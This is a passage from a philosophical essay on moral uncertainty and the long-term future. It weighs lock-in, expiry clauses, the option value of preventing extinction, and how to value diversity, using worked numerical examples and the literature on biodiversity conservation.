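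MacAskill thinks expiry dates are most useful where people don't yet know enough to decide well, as with the rights of AIs and the ownership of space. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) suggests that short commitments could also grow into a long reflection. The country leading in AI might pause development for a month, then renew the pause each month for as long as the delay seemed worthwhile. Or a world convention could adopt a constitution for one year and then renegotiate it.

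One commenter on the essay pointed out that people who want faster progress may see a one-month pause as the start of an indefinite one and oppose it from the start. Another observed that a series of constitutions, each lasting longer than the one before, could itself gradually lead to lock-in. The record of expiry clauses gives some support to this second worry. According to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, legislators may win over opponents of a temporary law by promising a serious review, but the law can become permanent if the political mood changes or the review omits something important.

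Goldstein and Salib would rather rely on ordinary liberal institutions, adapted to include AIs. They are also less worried than MacAskill about values becoming fixed. If welfare means getting what you want, markets can serve people well even if nobody's values ever improve. They concede that lock-in is more worrying if some things are good for people whether or not they want them, so anyone unsure which account of welfare is right still has a reason to avoid lock-in.

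| Proposal | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reflection | Safety, and a delay before irreversible steps | What people finally aim for | Unspecified, but it would need power over everyone who might break the delay |
| Viatopia | Low risk, cooperation and good conditions for debate | The destination and most of the institutions | Unspecified |
| Temporary commitments | A set of rules for a limited period | Whether to keep the rules | Whoever votes on renewal |
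| Liberal institutions | Elections, divided powers and property rights | What people believe, buy and vote for | Courts, voters and competing centres of power |

### A world government with an expiry date

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a strong world government that would remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century, but whose authoritarian control and loss of diversity would make the future 5 per cent less valuable. If a future with neither extinction nor this government is worth 100, refusing the government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it 95. People should give up openness for safety in this way only if the risk removed is larger than the share of value lost. They should therefore accept the government only if the risk is above 5 per cent or, if the risk stays at 1 per cent, the loss is below 1 per cent.

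Several changes to the case move the break-even point.

| Assumption | Refuse | Accept | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 99 | 95 | A 5% risk of extinction |
| The 1% risk returns every century for six centuries | 94.1 | 95 | Between five and six centuries |
| After extinction, there is a 75% chance that an equally good civilisation takes humanity's place | 99.75 | 95 | A 20% risk of extinction |
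| The government has a 20% chance of becoming permanent and otherwise ends soon | 99 | 99 | A 20% chance of permanence |

The government does better in the second row because it gives something up for protection only once, while the danger keeps returning. The third row uses rough guesses from *Persistent Path-Dependence*. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals didn't, and he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if nobody on Earth did at about even. If both chances are 50 per cent, the chance that our part of the universe stays empty is only 25 per cent.

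In the last row, accepting the world government is better as long as the chance that it would be permanent is below 20 per cent. People who think the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade should therefore accept it, while people who think it would probably last forever should refuse.

An expiry clause can give people an authoritarian government's protection without the permanent loss only if the danger has passed by the time the government ends and people can still use the clause. Suppose the government becomes better at surviving its reviews, so that the chance of ending it halves each time. The first review would then need a better than 60 per cent chance of ending the government to keep the chance of permanence below 20 per cent. An authoritarian government would have every opportunity to prevent the review from reaching that threshold.

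### What a long delay would cost

If civilisation can last a billion years, a thousand-year delay uses up a millionth of that time. The dangers during the delay matter far more. A 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each century would add up to about 1 per cent over the thousand years, which is ten thousand times the share lost to the delay itself. A 3 per cent chance of permanent tyranny each century would add up to about 26 per cent.

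Ord and MacAskill's proposal allows for this, since the reflection doesn't count as having begun until people are safe from catastrophe. It doesn't show that they can become safe without a powerful enforcer. The burden would also fall mostly on people alive during the delay, who might go without cures and wealth that faster progress would have brought. On a view that gives all generations equal weight, they would be a tiny minority of everyone affected, but they are the only people who could vote on the delay or break it.

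### People who won't wait

Whoever expands fastest may end up controlling an open world. MacAskill rejects a completely laissez-faire approach because he expects the ideologies that produce the greatest military power to suppress the rest. Even a few impatient groups could end a delay in settling space for everyone. Suppose a hundred countries agree not to settle other star systems, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking the agreement in any year. The chance that they all keep it is only 37 per cent over ten years and less than 1 per cent over fifty. If star systems are easy to defend, a country that breaks the agreement may keep the systems it takes.

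*How to Make the Future Better* suggests starting with small measures that few people would oppose today. For example, a new space treaty could require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system, or limits could take effect once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. MacAskill also thinks rival countries have good reasons to cooperate. Most leaders would dislike explosive change, spies would probably detect cheating, and a guaranteed 80 per cent of a very large gain is better than an 80 per cent chance of all of it.

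These reasons are stronger for AI development than for settling space, because countries developing AI can respond to each other's moves for years. Once a country had launched a probe at close to the speed of light, its rivals couldn't call it back. They could still punish that country if it hadn't grown too powerful by then.

### A rule that not everyone wants

A ban on lock-in isn't neutral between moral views. MacAskill observes that leaving the future open can look reckless to anyone with firm values. Liberals and fascists, for example, may both be unwilling to risk the other side taking power later. Hedging is a response to moral doubt, so people this certain have little reason to do it.

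They might still accept the ban as a bargain. Suppose five groups each have a one in five chance of winning a contest to impose their values forever, and each thinks the future would be worthless if another group won. Each should prefer an open world if it expects to achieve more than a fifth of what it wants there, for example by governing its own territory and trading with the others. But a group with a 90 per cent chance of winning would need to expect more than 90 per cent of what it wants, so the ban is much easier to agree on before any group becomes that likely to win.

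## Who would use the options, and what if they choose badly?

An open future is valuable only if the people who inherit the choice use it well. Writers on the long-term future have debated this mostly in connection with human extinction. One argument is that we should prevent extinction even if we don't know whether humanity's future will be good or bad, because extinction is irreversible. Wiser descendants could judge the question better and decide not to spread beyond Earth if the prospects looked bad. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, finds versions of this argument in the work of Nick Bostrom and of MacAskill, who wrote in 2014 that a surviving humanity can always let itself die out later or, more realistically, reduce its numbers.

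A similar argument plausibly applies to a single person. Burri (2021), in *The option value of life*, considers a patient with an incurable disease that will probably be very painful. Burri argues that staying alive can be rational even if the years ahead look bad on average, because the symptoms may turn out to be mild and the patient can reconsider if they don't.

In that case, the person who might suffer is also the one who can reconsider, but in a civilisation they may be different people. Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, points out that those who suffer are less likely to have any options. If selfish descendants found it useful to create powerless beings who suffered, those beings couldn't stop the suffering, and their creators might not want to. A commenter on the paper adds that the outcome then depends on how good a life has to be to be worth living,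 since most powerless beings would probably fall short of a high standard.

### Options that are missing when people need them

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, ask what it would take for future people to decide, on moral grounds, not to settle space. Those people would need good values, an accurate idea of what settlement would be like, and enough unselfishness to give up the profits. They would also need to coordinate so well that no group started settling on its own. A little progress on each of these wouldn't help, because people who fell short on any one would probably settle space anyway.

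But people who met all these conditions would probably settle space in a fairly good way if they did go ahead. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most of the harm to come from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who wouldn't use the option to stop.

Suppose careful people control 80 per cent of possible futures, and 5 per cent of those futures would still go badly wrong. Indifferent people control the other 20 per cent, and 90 per cent of those would go badly wrong. The total chance that the future goes badly wrong is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.22. If careful people always notice the danger in time and stop, and indifferent people never do, the option to stop removes 0.04 of this 0.22, or about 18 per cent of the total risk.

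The option matters even less in Brauner and Grosse-Holz's own example, which also uses made-up numbers. They suppose they are equally unsure whether they would end up with a view focused on preventing bad things or a more balanced one, and whether good or indifferent agents will control the future.

| View they would reach after reflection | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents in control |
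|---|---|---|
| Focused on preventing bad things | −100 | −10, or 0 with the option |
| Balanced | −5 | 100 |

The option removes 10 of the 115 units of harm. It raises the average value of settling space from −3.75 to −1.25, which is still negative. Brauner and Grosse-Holz nevertheless favour reducing extinction risk, mostly for reasons unrelated to option value.

Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, makes the same objection on behalf of "downside-focused" views, which in practice prioritize making bad things less likely over making very good things more likely. Some people had argued that even 1 to 20 per cent confidence in the opposite, "upside-focused" views was enough to make preventing extinction a top priority, since later generations could still adopt a downside-focused view if it proved correct. Gloor replies that they would act on that view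 only if thoughtful altruists controlled the future, when it would be least needed, because most future suffering will probably come from events that pass a point of no return before compassionate people can intervene.

In the 80/20 example, the option rarely changes whether survival is better than extinction. If a good future is worth 1 and extinction 0, survival without the option is better as long as a terrible future is less than about 3.5 times as bad as a good one is good (0.78 ÷ 0.22). With the option, the limit rises to about 4.3, so the option changes the answer only for people who put the ratio between those two figures. If the indifferent could also be relied on to stop, survival would be better however bad the terrible futures were.

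Gloor still thinks downside-focused altruists shouldn't make extinction more likely, and should instead look for ways to reduce suffering that people with other values can support. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* likewise concludes that people should put some effort into improving the future in case humanity survives.

### When an option does harm

A commenter on that essay points out that option value comes with "option disvalue". People who keep the future open also keep terrible futures possible, including ones in which they lose control altogether.

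Rozendal notes that if a small group of altruists could end a bad future, a small group of ambitious people could end a wonderful one. Even careful people could use an option badly. Suppose the careful people in the example stop 80 per cent of the terrible futures, but also stop 5 per cent of the good ones by mistake. That lowers the probability of a terrible future by 0.032 and of a good one by 0.038. If losing a good future matters as much as preventing a terrible one, they would do better without the option.

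Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this option is very unlikely to have negative value, because people who give up settling space for altruistic reasons probably wouldn't do so in exactly the cases where settling would be good. But good futures outnumber bad ones by 19 to 1 among those that careful people control, so mistaking even a small share of the good ones for bad would be enough to make the option harmful.

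*The option value of civilization* (2019), a post by technicalities, discusses a letter that compares the future to a financial option. An option to buy a share is worth more when the share's price is more volatile, because the holder can profit from a rise and ignore a fall. In a comment, Kit objects that people can ignore the bad outcomes only to the extent that future altruists control whether the world continues. People should therefore accept a wider range of futures, with more extreme good and bad outcomes, only in proportion to this control.

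Suppose a policy makes two new futures possible, and without intervention they are equally likely. One is worth 1 and the other −2. Later generations can replace the bad future with one worth 0 if they foresee it. The policy is worthwhile only if they would do this more than half the time. If the bad future is worth −10, they have to succeed more than 90 per cent of the time, and if it is worth −100, more than 99 per cent. Gloor estimates that a view is downside-focused if it treats reducing extreme suffering as perhaps 100 or 1,000 times as important as creating the greatest happiness. People with such views would welcome a wider range of futures only if they expected later generations to prevent the bad ones almost every time.

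### Options that belong to somebody else

Another commenter on *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* says the argument is most convincing when the same person keeps an option open and later uses it. Humanity is "a very different agent from myself", and may do the opposite of what this commenter would want. Thoughtful people might accept enormous suffering for enormous benefits, or insist on harsh retribution. Careful reflection wouldn't necessarily help, just as nobody else would be reassured if machines that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips paused to reflect on whether to make them green or blue.

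Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that people with very unusual values have less reason to keep options open. Their example is Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering and takes seriously the idea that the basic processes of physics might be sentient. Tomasik thinks that even if future people came to share this concern, they would be more likely to make physics livelier, which he would oppose. New moral knowledge could therefore make other people's choices worse by his values.

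Partial agreement with our descendants may be enough, however. Brauner and Grosse-Holz imagine that we value only X, while our descendants value X, Y and Z equally. If our descendants know far more than we do, leaving the decision to them might still produce more X. For example, if they devoted a third of their resources to X but used that third four times as effectively as we could, they would produce a third more X than we would by devoting all of the same resources to it.

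Doubts about who will decide can greatly weaken the case for delay. In the earlier example, waiting to learn which moral theory is true was worthwhile if the chance of learning was above one in six. This assumed that the later decision-makers would try to do what was best. If there is a 20 per cent chance that they will be indifferent and achieve nothing of value on either theory, the chance of learning has to be above 58 per cent for waiting to be worthwhile.

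But the people who could settle the future today might be indifferent too. If the chance of that is also 20 per cent, acting now is worth 48 instead of 60, and the threshold falls back to one in six. So someone who wants to decide now has to show not only that later generations might choose badly, but that they are less trustworthy than whoever would decide today.

### What remains of the argument

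Gloor thinks a less naive version of the argument still gives people a considerably stronger reason to prevent extinction, though not an overwhelming one. Three considerations support it. Some danger would remain even after long reflection, as in the example, where 5 per cent of careful people's futures go wrong. Later generations will also know more, and may find that they have misjudged which dangers matter. Finally, if many people come to hold upside-focused views after reflection, the future will probably contain more of what those views value than we expect today.

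The second consideration could matter even to people who mainly want to reduce suffering, because the universe may already contain suffering that only a surviving civilisation could relieve. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate, using what they call wild guesses, that future people would relieve twice as much existing harm as the harm they would deliberately create. They treat this estimate as an upper limit because there may not be that much harm to relieve. Gloor is more doubtful because the observable universe appears empty.

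The value of an option also depends on what people are uncertain about. Brauner and Grosse-Holz explain that an option is worth a lot to someone who trusts future people but doesn't know which moral view is right, and nothing to someone whose only doubt is whether future people will be altruistic. The hedging argument starts from moral uncertainty, so it suits the first person much better than the second.

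The objection also applies less directly to avoiding lock-in than to avoiding extinction. One commenter on *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* suggested that preventing undesirable lock-ins is good even if the future is likely to be bad, because it doesn't add a future where there would otherwise be none. The author replied that a lock-in can be bad and still prevent something worse.

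In the 80/20 example, if good and bad count equally, the open future with the option is worth 0.60, which is better than a permanent but mediocre society worth 0.3. If terrible futures are ten times as bad as good ones are good, the open future is worth −1.02, and even a mildly bad lock-in worth −0.5 would be better. On nearly every view, it is still better to prevent a lock-in by the indifferent people in the example, because such a lock-in would leave them in control of a future that would probably go wrong.

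Another response is to try to improve the people who will decide. Raising the share of futures controlled by careful people from 80 to 85 per cent would prevent 0.0425 of terrible futures even if nobody had an option to stop, slightly more than the 0.04 that the option prevents. The two also work well together, because the option is worth more when more of its holders are careful.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that efforts to prevent extinction often promote peace and international cooperation, which should lead to wiser decisions later. They admit that narrowly targeted projects probably have a smaller and less certain effect. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, compares extending the future without improving it to buying more tickets in a lottery where the share of terrible results stays the same. Knutsson (2025) notes in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and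 disasters* that measures against one danger, such as extinction, may increase another, such as vast suffering.

### From survival to variety

Variety, unlike openness, can help even if nobody makes a good choice later, so the objection that people might choose badly counts less against it. An indifferent group that controlled one region could ruin that region without ruining the rest.

However, variety usually spreads power among many groups, which affects whether they can prevent a disaster together. Suppose each of ten regions has an independent 80 per cent chance of being controlled by careful people, and one irreversible step would harm them all.

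| What it takes to prevent the step | Chance of preventing it with one decider | Chance with ten regions |
|---|---|---|
| Every region must hold back | 80% | 11% |
| At least six careful regions can stop the others | 80% | 97% |
| Any careful region can veto it | 80% | almost 100% |

Dispersed power therefore makes things much worse if a single region can cause the harm, as when one country could start a race to settle space, but much better if careful regions can restrain the others. A veto can also block good steps, and there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of the ten regions is under indifferent control and might use its veto selfishly. If the regions all grew out of the same flawed culture, so that either all or none of them were careful, the chance of avoiding the harm would be 80 per cent in every case.

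In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's example of such restraint, 5 per cent of a society wants to make a powerless group suffer and the other 95 per cent are opposed. Laws would probably keep the share who inflict the suffering below 5 per cent. Gloor describes a future without this protection, in which everyone, including a few sadists, gets an astronomical amount of resources to use as they like. Power is widely dispersed in both cases, but the majority could protect the victims only in the first.

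Distance could remove that protection. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni warns that if people settle space before they have reflected together for long enough, the resulting civilisations may be too far apart to coordinate on preventing suffering or on any other moral priority. With ten regions, careful people would still control eight on average, but they could do nothing about any horrific regions elsewhere. People who want both variety and restraint would have to agree on common rules, and a way to enforce them, before they spread out.

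*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), a reply to the philosopher Phil Torres, argues that arguments against cosmic diversity based on the risk of suffering come dangerously close to arguments against diversity as such, and so invite totalitarianism. The warning is fair against anyone who would prevent bad choices by letting a single ruler make every choice. In the 80/20 example, there is a 20 per cent chance that this ruler would be indifferent, and nobody else could intervene.

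## Does the argument justify complexity, or only keeping options?

Suppose people somehow became certain that uniform bliss is the best use of every resource. They would have nothing left to hedge against, so hedging would no longer be a reason to avoid filling the universe with copies of one blissful life.

The reason for a mixture weakens long before people reach certainty. In the example where value grows with the square root of resources, theory B gets 31 per cent of the resources when people have 60 per cent confidence in theory A, about 1 per cent when they have 90 per cent confidence, and 0.01 per cent when they have 99 per cent. Variety could even produce the evidence that removes the reason for keeping it. If experiments in ten thousand societies proved that one way of life was best, hedging would give people no reason to keep the other 9,999.

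Someone who would still object to the copies must want variety for a reason other than hedging, most likely because they think it has final value. This doesn't count against hedging today, since nobody is close to certainty. If the doubts never go away, a permanent mixture can be right. But hedging supports complexity only while people remain unsure, and only if complexity helps them.

### A civilisation that stores everything

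A civilisation with very little variety could still become almost anything. Suppose a billion people share one language, one religion and one way of life, but have settled no other star systems and used up few resources. Their archives contain every book, genome and recorded ritual from Earth's past, and the people who will decide what happens next are careful and well informed. If the aim is to keep options open, it is hard to see what ten thousand living cultures would add.

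One answer is that archives can't hold everything. Much of a craft or religious practice is tacit knowledge, which people can't put into words and learners pick up by working beside someone who has it. Sayre (2017), in *The Alexandrian Library of Life*, makes a related point about the popular comparison between species and library books. Copies of a printed book are interchangeable, but the library of Alexandria held manuscripts, and even manuscripts of the same text differ. Ways of life are like manuscripts too, since two monasteries that follow the same rule still differ in many ways.

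The revival of Hebrew shows both the value and the limits of storage. Hebrew became an everyday spoken language again around 1900, after many centuries of use mainly in prayer, study and writing. But it had never existed only in archives, because there were always people who could read it and cared about it.

There is also a danger that nobody will look in the archive. Gerard Manley Hopkins wrote of some felled poplars near Oxford that "After-comers cannot guess the beauty been." Westeren points out that people have since replanted those trees twice, so Hopkins was wrong that they were gone for good. But people only replant what somebody wants back. A value with no living advocates may stay in the archive even if it would be easy to revive.

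The value of archiving a tradition depends on whether people will later look for it and be able to revive it. To use invented numbers, suppose a tradition has a 1 per cent chance of containing something worth 300. Keeping it alive uses resources worth 1, and archiving it uses resources worth 0.01. Keeping it alive is then worth 3 − 1 = 2. If attempts to revive it from the archive would succeed half the time, archiving is worth 1.49. Archiving would be the better choice if they succeeded more than about two-thirds of the time. But if they succeed half the time and there is only a one in five chance that anyone thinks to look, archiving is worth 0.29.

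These are good reasons to keep traditions alive, but they don't require many people. Ten thousand traditions with ten thousand members each would include 100 million people, a little over 1 per cent of the world's present population. Very small communities might die out or give in to pressure from the majority, so the number needed could be several times higher. That would still leave most of the population, and nearly all the resources in the universe, free for a single use.

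Ian Carter, a political philosopher who writes about freedom, has a more general argument for having many options. He thinks that because people don't know what they will need, options have instrumental value even when nobody can tell which ones will turn out to be useful. Westeren cites Carter for the view that having more options is always valuable, but relies on option value instead because it is less controversial.

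Carter's claim is plausible, but it concerns what people can do, whether or not anyone is doing it yet. The civilisation with the archives has as many options as a more varied one, except for those that disappear when nobody practises them. The number of options can also be misleading, because if one of a hundred versions of the same thing turns out to be worthless, the rest may be too.

### Frozen variety and noise

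The immortal dictator's ten thousand frozen societies contain a lot of complexity but leave no options open. Suppose 1 per cent of these societies are valuable according to the true moral theory and the rest are worthless. On a linear view, this future is certain to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value.

An open world might start with the same mixture but have a 75 per cent chance of falling under a permanent and worthless tyranny. If it escapes, there is a 10 per cent chance that people will discover which societies are right and copy them everywhere. Otherwise the mixture stays as it is. This open world is worth 0.25 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 0.027, which is nearly three times as good as the frozen one despite the high risk of tyranny.

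The comparison changes if the true theory is easy to satisfy. If 1 per cent of resources is enough for the best possible future, the frozen world is worth 1 and the open world only 0.25. Someone confident enough in such theories could reasonably want to freeze a varied future in place, even though doing so would end all learning about value. Hedging can therefore favour complexity without openness, as well as the reverse.

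A civilisation could also arrange the dust of a million planets into a million different random patterns. By one standard measure these patterns are extremely complex, because no description of a random pattern is likely to be much shorter than the pattern. But no plausible moral theory values them, so they provide no hedge against moral uncertainty. A future divided between bliss and achievement is a far better hedge, even though it contains only two kinds of thing, because each is valued by some plausible theory.

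Even if every present theory is mistaken and later generations love random patterns, there is no need to preserve any now, because those generations could make as many as they liked. But a language or a rainforest took a long history to produce, and nobody could make it again from nothing.

### Noah's Ark

People who hedge therefore need some way to tell which differences are worth paying for. The economist Martin Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, developed a formula for ranking conservation projects. Noah has limited space on the ark, and taking a species aboard raises its chance of survival. He should rank each species by this score:

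(distinctiveness + direct value) × gain in survival probability ÷ cost

Distinctiveness is how different a species is from the others. Direct value is how much people like or value the species (University of Texas, 2014). The formula could also rank ways of life, as in this invented example.

| Way of life | Distinctiveness | Direct value | Gain in survival probability | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
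| A silent religious order unlike any other | 9 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3.0 |
| One of many similar fishing villages | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| A remote community with its own language | 8 | 2 | 0.6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| A popular city culture | 3 | 9 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.24 |

With a budget of 2, people should protect the religious order and the fishing village. The city culture has the most total value, but it ranks last because it will almost certainly survive without help.

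Weitzman (1993), in *What to Preserve?*, used real estimates for the world's fifteen species of crane. Experts gave the whooping crane and the Siberian crane the same 35 per cent chance of dying out in the wild within 50 years. But the whooping crane has a close relative that is fairly safe, the Eurasian crane, at a genetic distance of 29 on the paper's scale. The Siberian crane's closest relative is at a distance of 107. If distinctiveness is the distance to the closest relative, and saving either bird would cost the same, the Siberian crane should have priority unless people value the whooping crane for itself at least 78 points more than the Siberian crane.

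Weitzman notes that people who say they want to save the whooping crane for the sake of diversity often value it because it is beautiful or majestic. On his account, losing one of two identical populations does not reduce diversity. By the same reasoning, a trillion copies of one blissful life are no more diverse than a single copy.

People tend to protect what they already like. Harvard Magazine (1999) reported that less than $10,000 had gone to saving the sand skink, a lizard that represents an entire genus and was in danger of vanishing. People choosing which ways of life to keep would probably neglect unfamiliar ones too. Such neglect is a particular problem for a hedge against moral error, because people judge direct value by their present values, and those values might be wrong.

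Weitzman also proved that the best policy in his model is to spend the whole budget on giving a few species the most protection possible, and to leave the rest with the least. This may disappoint people who expect a concern for diversity to favour spreading resources. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019) describes his example of two species with survival probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Noah can raise either probability by 0.01 for the same money, and he should help the safer species.

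Suppose the two species are libraries, each with 100 books of its own, and another 100 books are in both. Making the safer library completely safe saves 1.99 more books on average, because the shared books depend almost entirely on that library. Giving the same help to the endangered library saves only 1.01 more, since the shared books will probably survive anyway.

This result assumes that each extra point of survival probability costs the same. Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier (2014), in *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact*, cite evidence from threatened Australian birds that costs rise as the chance of extinction approaches zero. If costs rise steeply enough, spreading the budget can be better.

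Courtois and colleagues also point out that Weitzman's formula suits gene banks and zoos better than living ecosystems, because it leaves out how species affect each other. Suppose a predator has a distinctiveness of 10 and its prey 8, and that for the same cost Noah can raise the survival probability of either by 0.2. The formula ranks the predator first, with a score of 2 to the prey's 1.6. But if helping the prey also raises the predator's chance by 0.1, it is worth 1.6 + 1 = 2.6. Similarly, a monastery may depend on the farmers who feed it and the families whose children join it, so people might protect it best by helping its neighbours.

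Measures of diversity can also conflict. Mulier, Courtois and Figuieres (2015) compare Weitzman's index with one from ecology and find that the choice of index sometimes changes which species to protect. A more basic problem is that noise can be distinctive too. A community that spent every day reciting random syllables would be highly distinctive and might be selected for preservation even if its direct value was zero. A measure of distinctiveness used for a moral hedge should include only differences that somebody might reasonably value.

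### Does variety itself have option value?

Conservationists disagree about whether variety as such is worth keeping for its possible uses. Daniel Faith (2021), in *Valuation and Appreciation of Biodiversity*, argues that it is, because species nobody needs now may have features that benefit people in ways they can't foresee. He recommends measuring variety by phylogenetic diversity, the total length of the branches that connect a set of species on the evolutionary tree. Two species whose last common ancestor lived 10 million years ago are connected by 20 million years of branches, compared with 2 million if that ancestor lived 1 million years ago.

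Long branches matter because they usually mean more differences. *Phylogenetic diversity in conservation* explains that the real target is the range of features across a set of species, including undiscovered ones. Faith gives the example of traditional cultures in Nepal, New Zealand and South Africa that independently found the same medicinal property in three related plants, which had inherited it from a shared ancestor. This shows that unknown features can be useful, but it is a weak argument for keeping all three plants, since any one would have preserved the property.

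Maier (2018), in *Response to "Biodiversity's option value"*, denies that option value is a credible reason to conserve biodiversity. Faith had pointed to a long history of concern about narrowing people's future choices. Maier replies that such concern proves nothing, since slaveholders worried that freeing their slaves would narrow their own choices about how to produce crops. Maier also accuses Faith of shifting from describing option value as unforeseen future benefits to treating it, in his reply to Maier, as a benefit that people enjoy now.

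These two descriptions are compatible. Fire insurance benefits a homeowner today even if the house never catches fire, but only because houses sometimes burn down. Similarly, variety can make people more secure now only if it is likely enough to help them later.

Supporters of option value therefore still have to show that the likely benefits exceed the likely harms. Suppose an unknown species has a one in a thousand chance of bringing a benefit worth 100 and the same chance of causing equal harm, perhaps by carrying a disease. Keeping it is worth 0.1 if people can avoid the harm by leaving the species alone, and nothing if they can't. The same is true of ways of life, since others can decline a strange religion that keeps to itself but not one with an army.

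Another critic, Santana, argues that biodiversity is a poor target for conservation. *In defence of biodiversity* (Burch-Brown and Archer, 2017) defends it as a target but accepts that it doesn't cover everything. People who hedge can agree with the critics that some diversity, such as that of random patterns, is worthless. They can also draw from Faith the lesson that keeping only what some existing moral theory recommends gives no protection if the true theory is one nobody has thought of yet.

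### Keeping one of each kind

Westeren proposes preserving types of things that differ in the properties that might make them valuable. Someone might value the Puszta, a Hungarian steppe, because it is awe-inspiring, and the rolling hills of the South Downs because they are beautiful. Awe and beauty are different scales of value, so people have a reason to keep both landscapes. Once they have the Downs, a second range of beautiful hills adds much less.

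People should also keep examples from different categories, such as landscapes, plants and traditions, because later generations might find landscapes dull and prefer looking at small plants. What is preserved should be spread across the world so that people who value it can experience it. The last example of a kind deserves special protection, but the reason to protect it is weaker if something else has the same valuable property. For example, losing the last steppe matters less if other awe-inspiring landscapes remain.

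This proposal rules out near-duplicates and random noise, and Westeren also sees strong reasons not to preserve things that are harmful now. The proposal isn't a complete decision rule, and it can't protect everything. People often love a particular person or place, not just qualities that others share. Nobody can know which particular things later generations will love, and many of those things don't exist yet.

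Westeren assumes that people will keep having different ideas of a good life, and thinks humanity is unlikely to become a species of clones with the same tastes. This assumption is reasonable for the next few centuries, but much less secure for a civilisation that can design its inhabitants, because whoever designed them could give them all the same tastes. In that case, the argument would have to rest on the possibility that some things are valuable regardless of what anyone wants.

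The proposal also requires much less than a complex universe. A future could satisfy it by keeping one thriving example of every kind of life that might be valuable and using everything else for a single purpose.

### Complex values and the value of complexity

The fact that people value many things doesn't imply that the best future contains many kinds of life, though people sometimes defend a complex future by appealing to the complexity of human values, as in Yudkowsky's worry that leaving out a single value could ruin the future. One kind of life might combine all the things people value better than any other, as with the beings who are both blissful and wise, and the best future might then consist of copies of it.

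Someone with simple values can also value variety. In *Valuing Diversity* (2024), Livermore develops a view called heteric welfarism, which holds that diversity among subjective experiences is valuable, and suggests using Weitzman's measure of diversity to make the idea precise. A person could think that only experience matters and still prefer a thousand different joys to one joy repeated a thousand times.

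*Value pluralism supports portfolio approaches in conservation* (2026) argues that because several conflicting values may all be correct, conservationists should adopt a portfolio of approaches. This is a good reason for variety when no single approach serves every value well. But the argument depends on what the available approaches can do, and it doesn't imply that the portfolio is good in itself.

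Complex values strengthen the case for hedging in one way, because a long list of values is easier to get wrong. If ten things matter and people have an independent 95 per cent chance of recognising each, their chance of recognising all ten is only about 60 per cent.

Whether variety has final value is a separate question. Kubala, Lederman and Lovett, whom Westeren quotes, think that a world with more kinds of value is better, all else equal. *The ethics of species extinctions* reports disagreement about whether biological variety itself can have intrinsic value, or whether only its parts can, such as species and individual animals.

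### Counting variety once

Somebody who thinks variety probably has no final value can still have a reason to create it. Suppose people can fill the universe with identical lives or with varied lives that have 5 per cent less welfare. If only welfare matters, the identical lives are worth 1 and the varied lives 0.95. If variety has final value, the varied lives are worth 1 and the identical lives, say, 0.2. With 10 per cent confidence that variety has final value, the identical lives have an expected value of 0.9 + 0.02 = 0.92, and the varied lives 0.855 + 0.1 = 0.955. The varied lives have the higher expected value if this confidence is above about 6 per cent.

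This is the most direct argument from moral uncertainty for a complex future, and it doesn't require anyone to assert that variety is good in itself. It works here because the varied lives are nearly as good as the identical ones. If the varied lives were only half as good, people would need to be more than 38 per cent confident that variety has final value.

How much of the universe has to be varied depends on why variety matters. If the world is better for containing more kinds of thing, a small region with one example of each might be enough, and a small share of resources would provide most of the benefit. If each repetition of a life adds less value than the one before, the whole future would have to be varied to come close to the best possible one. A rule that divides resources in proportion to confidence would give variety a tenth of them in either case.

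People should not count this benefit again as instrumental. The example below compares a uniform future of bliss with a plural future under three views.

| View | Confidence | Uniform future | Plural future | Contribution to the plural future's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only bliss matters | 55% | 1 | 0.7 | −0.165 |
| Only achievement matters | 35% | 0 | 0.7 | +0.245 |
| Variety matters for its own sake | 10% | 0 | 1 | +0.10 |
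| Expected value | | 0.55 | 0.73 | +0.18 |

The plural future is better by 0.18, which already includes 0.10 for the possibility that variety has final value. Someone who says that hedging is worth 0.18, and then adds 0.10 because variety might be good in itself, counts that possibility twice. This mistake could change the decision. If the plural future also brought dangers that lowered its expected value by 0.2, it would be worse than the uniform one by 0.02, but the double count would make it look better by 0.08. Someone who argues for variety without relying on its possible final value can claim only 0.08 of the original 0.18.

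Instrumental benefits can overlap too. In *Economic value of biodiversity*, Bartkowski separates four sources of that value, including biodiversity's contribution to working ecosystems and the options it preserves for the future. The benefits of delay and variety can be separated in a similar way. In the earlier example of waiting to learn which theory is true, acting now was worth 60. Waiting is worth 64.8 if people have a 30 per cent chance of learning the truth and 72 if they have a 50 per cent chance. If variety raises the chance from 30 to 50 per cent, waiting is worth 12 more than acting now, with 4.8 due to the delay and 7.2 to variety. Crediting option value with the full 12 and then adding 7.2 for learning from variety would count the 7.2 twice.

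The same intuition can also be counted twice. Kubala, Lederman and Lovett say the reason to protect a distinctively valuable kind of object grows as fewer examples remain, and they explain this by the final value of variety. Westeren reaches the same conclusion from uncertainty about what will be valuable. The feeling that the last steppe matters more than one of many is therefore weaker evidence for the final value of variety than it may seem, because hedging could explain it just as well. Suppose someone's 10 per cent confidence that variety has final value rests on such feelings, and they decide that hedging accounts for half of that confidence. It should then fall to about 5 per cent, which is too low to justify the varied future in the example with identical lives.
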